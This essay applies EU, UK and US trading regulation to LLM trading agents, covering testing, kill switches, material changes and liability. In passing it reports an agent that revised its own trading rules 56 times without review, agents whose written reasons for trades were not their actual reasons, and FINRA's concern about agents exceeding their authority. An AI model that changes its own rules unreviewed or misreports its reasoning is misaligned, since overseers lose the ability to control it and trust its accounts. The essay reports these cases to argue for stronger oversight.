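The EU regulation requires a firm's testing methods to ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner". No sampling test of a language model can meet this standard, because after 3,000 independent decisions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.1 per cent. Taken literally, the standard would rule out language-model agents and probably a lot of older software.

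The rest of the regulation makes sense only if tests can miss faults. Before deployment, a firm must limit the number of instruments and venues, the size of positions, and the price, value and number of orders. These limits should be cautious even for an algorithm that has already worked elsewhere. Suppose a new agent's failure rate is 0.1 per cent and its limits keep the loss from each failure to 100 dollars. Failures in its first 1,000 decisions would cost an average of 100 dollars in total, and the owner would gain evidence from live trading before raising the limits.

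The system must switch itself off after a set number of repeated executions and stay off until a designated person restarts it. Such a rule would have stopped Knight's router early. But a separate count for each vault might have shown nothing unusual during the FEET rush in DX Terminal Pro.

The regulation therefore also requires limits, where appropriate, on the firm's exposure, both to one instrument and overall. These limits are meant mainly to protect the firm's own capital, whereas the FEET buyers spent their owners' money. But the firm must also monitor all activity under its trading code, including its clients', for signs of disorderly trading. An operator with that duty would have had to monitor the whole fleet as well as each vault.

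The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk function that does not report to that trader must both monitor trading in real time. In a company with three employees that runs a trading agent, the person who wrote the agent's prompt may also be the only one watching its trades.

The yearly stress test only requires a firm to show that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. In the FEET rush, purchases alone peaked at more than 40 times the event's average rate for all on-chain actions. A new fleet also has no six-month history on which to base the test. Because the test measures whether the computers can keep up, it would not catch an agent that processes every message on time but tries to sell when there are no buyers. The regulation separately requires algorithms to work in stressed markets, but it lets the firm choose the scenarios.

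### Stopping orders and managing positions

The stop function required by EU rules cancels orders that have not yet executed. It does not close positions, so a stopped agent's positions can still be liquidated, as the crash of October 2025 showed. The regulation separately requires a firm's emergency plans to include other ways to manage its outstanding orders and positions, and the firm must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market.

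Even cancelling an order is harder on a blockchain, because no exchange can withdraw a pending swap on request. The sender can submit a replacement with the same sequence number and a higher fee, but the original may be processed first. For an equivalent of the stop function, an operator has to revoke the agent's key or pause the vault, and the last few transactions may still settle.

### Does a new prompt need a new test?

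Neither EU regulation on algorithmic trading nor the law behind it mentions AI. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explains how it thinks they apply in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It describes the briefing as non-binding, though national regulators will use it in their inspections.

A firm must test an algorithm again after each material change. ESMA defines a material change as any modification that may alter the algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its examples include changed decision rules, a new data feed or outside provider, and "retraining or modifying machine learning components". ESMA recommends that firms consider a new test in these cases.

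A change of model easily fits this list. The briefing doesn't mention prompts, but many prompt edits would meet the definition. For example, when DXRG moved the fee sentence in its prompt, its agents' reasoning changed markedly. Correcting a spelling mistake would probably not count, but the developer can't be sure without running some replays. The safest course is to run a short standard test after every edit and a full one if the results differ.

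A provider can also change a model without telling the firms that use it. ESMA holds a firm fully responsible for the algorithms it buys, and says the firm must be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. The firm should therefore fix the model version in its contract, or at least require notice of changes, because otherwise it can't know when a new test is due.

ESMA also warns that many small changes can add up to a material one, as can happen in an agent with a memory. Each lesson that AllPath's agent stored could affect later decisions, but none would look like a new software release. A firm could deal with this by testing the agent at fixed intervals with its current memory.

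Self-revision is a bigger problem. AllPath automatically applied 56 revisions to its trading rules in about five weeks. It fell outside the regulation because it belonged to an individual with a paper account. In a regulated firm, a person chosen by senior management must review any material change before it takes effect. ESMA's examples of material changes include altering how an algorithm decides on price, timing or quantity, so many of the 56 revisions would have needed a reviewer. For material changes, the EU regulation therefore rules out the arrangement that AllPath's operator adopted after 27 August.

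ESMA doesn't say whether a customer's free-text instruction to an agent, such as "buy the dips", counts as a change to the algorithm or as an ordinary input. Treating it as an input is more sensible, because the service would be impossible to run if every instruction counted as a new algorithm. The firm should then test the agent on a wide range of instructions, including contradictory and reckless ones.

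### Human approval and hard blocks

ESMA counts a trade as algorithmic if software has chosen the price, quantity or timing, even when a trader confirms it, so a firm cannot avoid the rules by having a person approve each order. The definition excludes systems that only alert a trader to an opportunity and leave every detail of the order to that person. The EU regulation exempts algorithms from its testing rules if they only choose investments and a person carries out the orders without automation.

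The briefing distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader can't override, from soft blocks, which give a warning. A trader must not get around a hard block by splitting an order. To prevent loops, ESMA also expects firms to add up the small orders that an algorithm creates and compare the total with the original order. Knight's router had no such check. A daily cap in a vault contract similarly checks the total across many transactions.

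Firms should also record how often their controls block an order, a figure missing from the published results of DX Terminal Pro.

ESMA names generative AI among the technologies that firms should consider when they set these limits, and says that algorithms should be explainable. The law firm CMS's commentary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, notes that many AI tools may not be explainable. A firm could file the reasons that an agent writes for its trades, but DXRG's test with rotated token names showed that these may not be the agent's actual reasons.

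### The AI Act and other official statements

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on a list of high-risk uses. AI used for trading is not on the list, according to ESMA, although the list is subject to yearly review. The financial uses listed include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, CMS notes. An agent that chats with its owner may still have to disclose that it is an AI system, but the owner can't judge from that disclosure whether it trades well.

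In the United States, FINRA's annual report discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA lists risks including agents that act without human approval or exceed their authority, and decisions that are hard to audit. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that some brokers are already considering agents that devise trading strategies and execute orders.

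FINRA has suggested that firms restrict what agents can access, track their actions and limit what they can do, according to a summary by the consultancy iason. Firms need only consider these measures, but they must still follow the existing rules on supervision and market access, whatever software they use.

Central banks have focused on what many agents might do together. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading firms using similar AI models could take similar positions and amplify a shock. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, published a report on how authorities can monitor the financial sector's dependence on a few AI suppliers. A firm cannot settle either concern by testing its own agent.

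### An agent in the user's own wallet

The rules on automated trading rely on firms that control access to the market. An exchange admits only certain firms, and a firm that gives customers access must control their orders. If the customer is not a regulated firm, ESMA makes the firm that provides access solely responsible for compliance. A Uniswap pool admits anyone who sends a valid transaction, so no access provider exists to control orders or be held responsible for compliance.

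Whether these rules apply also depends on the asset traded. The US rule covers securities, and SEC staff said in February 2025 that typical memecoins are not securities. On that view, the rule would not have applied to the trades in DX Terminal Pro, whoever had placed them. The EU regulation covers financial instruments, which do not include ether.

Who runs the agent also matters. If a user runs open-source software on a home computer and gives it the key to a wallet, the user is trading for themselves, and no one is providing a service. In DX Terminal Pro, by contrast, owners depended on a company for every ordinary trade.

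For this second kind of agent, someone could carry out most of the duties:

| Duty | Who could carry it out | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before launch and after changes | Agent company | Users can't see what it tested |
| Limits on orders | Vault contract | Owners may set them too high |
| Real-time monitoring | Agent company, or anyone who reads the blockchain | An outsider may have no power to stop the agent |
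| Stop function | Owner or agent company | Positions stay open |
| Yearly assessment | Agent company | Nobody independent checks it |

Whether the law requires any of this depends on the country.

### The EU, the UK and the United States

The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires crypto service providers to obtain authorisation. Its preamble excludes services provided "in a fully decentralised manner without any intermediary", but includes those that are only partly decentralised. The regulation does not define "fully decentralised".

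A user who runs an agent at home needs no authorisation to trade with their own money, but a company that runs agents for customers looks much more like an intermediary, even if the trades take place in a decentralised pool. MiCA regulates portfolio management, which means managing a client's crypto-assets at the manager's discretion under the client's mandate. An agent that chooses trades for one owner's vault comes close to this description. The company could reply that the owner sets the strategy and keeps control of the money, and it is unclear from MiCA's text which view is right.

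Authorisation would not bring the company under Regulation 2017/589. MiCA has its own conduct rules, and authorised firms must also follow EU rules on IT resilience, which require testing. But MiCA has no equivalent of the detailed requirements for trading algorithms in Regulation 2017/589, such as initial limits and five-second alerts.

The UK is introducing its own authorisation regime. The Financial Conduct Authority scheduled applications to open in September 2026, and the regime is due to take effect in October 2027. Under the government's stated policy, an activity needs no authorisation if it is truly decentralised, with no person carrying it on as a business. A company that charges for running agents would find it hard to argue that it is not carrying on a business.

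In the United States, a broker is someone in the business of carrying out securities transactions for others. A company whose agents trade tokenised shares for customers could meet that definition. Perpetual futures are derivatives, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates. In 2023, the CFTC won a judgment of about $644,000 against Ooki DAO, a group of token holders that ran a protocol for leveraged trading. The case shows that a regulator can sue a group with no company behind it, but it is a weak precedent because nobody appeared in court to defend the group.

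The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, published nine recommendations on DeFi in December 2023. It asks regulators to identify the "responsible persons" who control a DeFi service or have sufficient influence over it, even if the service is labelled "decentralised". These may include people who can change a contract's code or settings.

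For an agent, this test gives a clearer answer than asking how decentralised the market is. DXRG could change the prompt that every agent followed, and it chose to freeze that prompt in DX Terminal Pro. A developer who publishes an open-source framework has no such control over the copies that others run. IOSCO's recommendations have no legal force until a country adopts them.

### Who pays for an agent's mistakes

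Knight paid for its own error because it owed its customers only the shares in their 212 orders, and the excess trades were its own. A user whose agent makes a similar error normally bears the loss, as users do on all five retail platforms that Finder reviewed. Bankr promised reimbursement for a theft, not for bad trades.

So the agent company has less incentive than Knight had to prevent errors, and may even profit from them. In DX Terminal Pro, the protocol collected a 2 per cent fee on every swap, including sales based on invented rules, for a total of about 400,000 dollars over the event.

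The company's terms may not fully determine its liability. Under MiCA, an authorised firm that holds clients' assets or keys is liable for losses from incidents attributable to it, up to the market value of the assets when they were lost. This would cover keys stolen from the firm's servers, but not a poor trade by an agent. The firm and its client could also dispute the cap, because a token's quoted value can be far above what it would sell for, as with the tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away.

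The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injury and damage to property, but not purely financial loss. An owner whose agent has traded badly would have to rely on the contract or national law, and probably show that the company had promised something or failed to take reasonable care. Records of tests, versions and blocked orders would be important evidence, and the company holds nearly all of them.

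Courts have rarely had to decide how the law should treat an AI agent's errors. The closest case concerns software that followed fixed rules. In 2017, a fault at Quoine, a crypto exchange in Singapore, let a firm called B2C2 sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract. The court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the software to decide whether B2C2 had knowingly exploited a mistake, because the software always gave the same output for the same input.

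That reasoning is hard to apply to a language model. The developer of an agent does not write the rule that leads to a particular trade, and may first learn of it from the agent's explanation. A court could look instead at what the developer knew about the failure rate, or at what the owner wrote in the strategy. The choice would affect who has a reason to test the agent.

### Should agent companies have the same duties?

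The argument for extending the duties is that the risks are the same. An agent can repeat an error as fast as Knight's router did, relative to the money it has, and nobody can cancel trades on a blockchain. Its owner is usually less able than a professional trader to judge whether it works. The company, unlike the owners, can run the replays, compare versions and watch the whole fleet.

Opponents object first that there may be nobody to regulate. This is true of an agent that someone runs at home and of a contract that no one can change, but it is a weak defence for a company that has a website, runs a server and charges a fee. Regulators could start with those companies and leave the published code alone. Some services would then move their servers abroad or release their software for users to run themselves, and those users would also lose the company's monitoring.

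Cost is a better objection. DX Terminal Pro's vaults held an average of less than 1,800 dollars each. A company that managed 1,000 such vaults for a yearly fee of 1 per cent would earn less than 18,000 dollars, which is too little to pay for an independent risk officer. But the EU regulation already takes account of a firm's size and complexity, and some of the duties are cheap. DXRG's cheaper replay of saved situations cost 8 dollars, so running it after each of 56 revisions would cost less than 450 dollars. Order limits in the vault contract need no staff once they work.

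Most of the duties don't interfere with a user's right to take risks. Many owners in DX Terminal Pro chose to gamble on memecoins after DXRG had warned them that the agents might act unpredictably. A rule that stopped them from losing money would have ended the event, but testing the harness, checking versions and publishing the number of blocked orders would have left every strategy available.

This argument also covers only the user's own losses. The US rule requires brokers to control their market access, partly to protect other participants, and Knight's error changed the prices that other investors paid and received. One agent with 1,800 dollars can hardly move prices in a large pool, but thousands of agents using the same prompt can. Their owners did not choose that risk, because none of them could see what the others had asked for. Only the company that runs the fleet can monitor and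 limit all of it, and a duty to do so is easier to justify than a duty to protect each owner from a bad trade.
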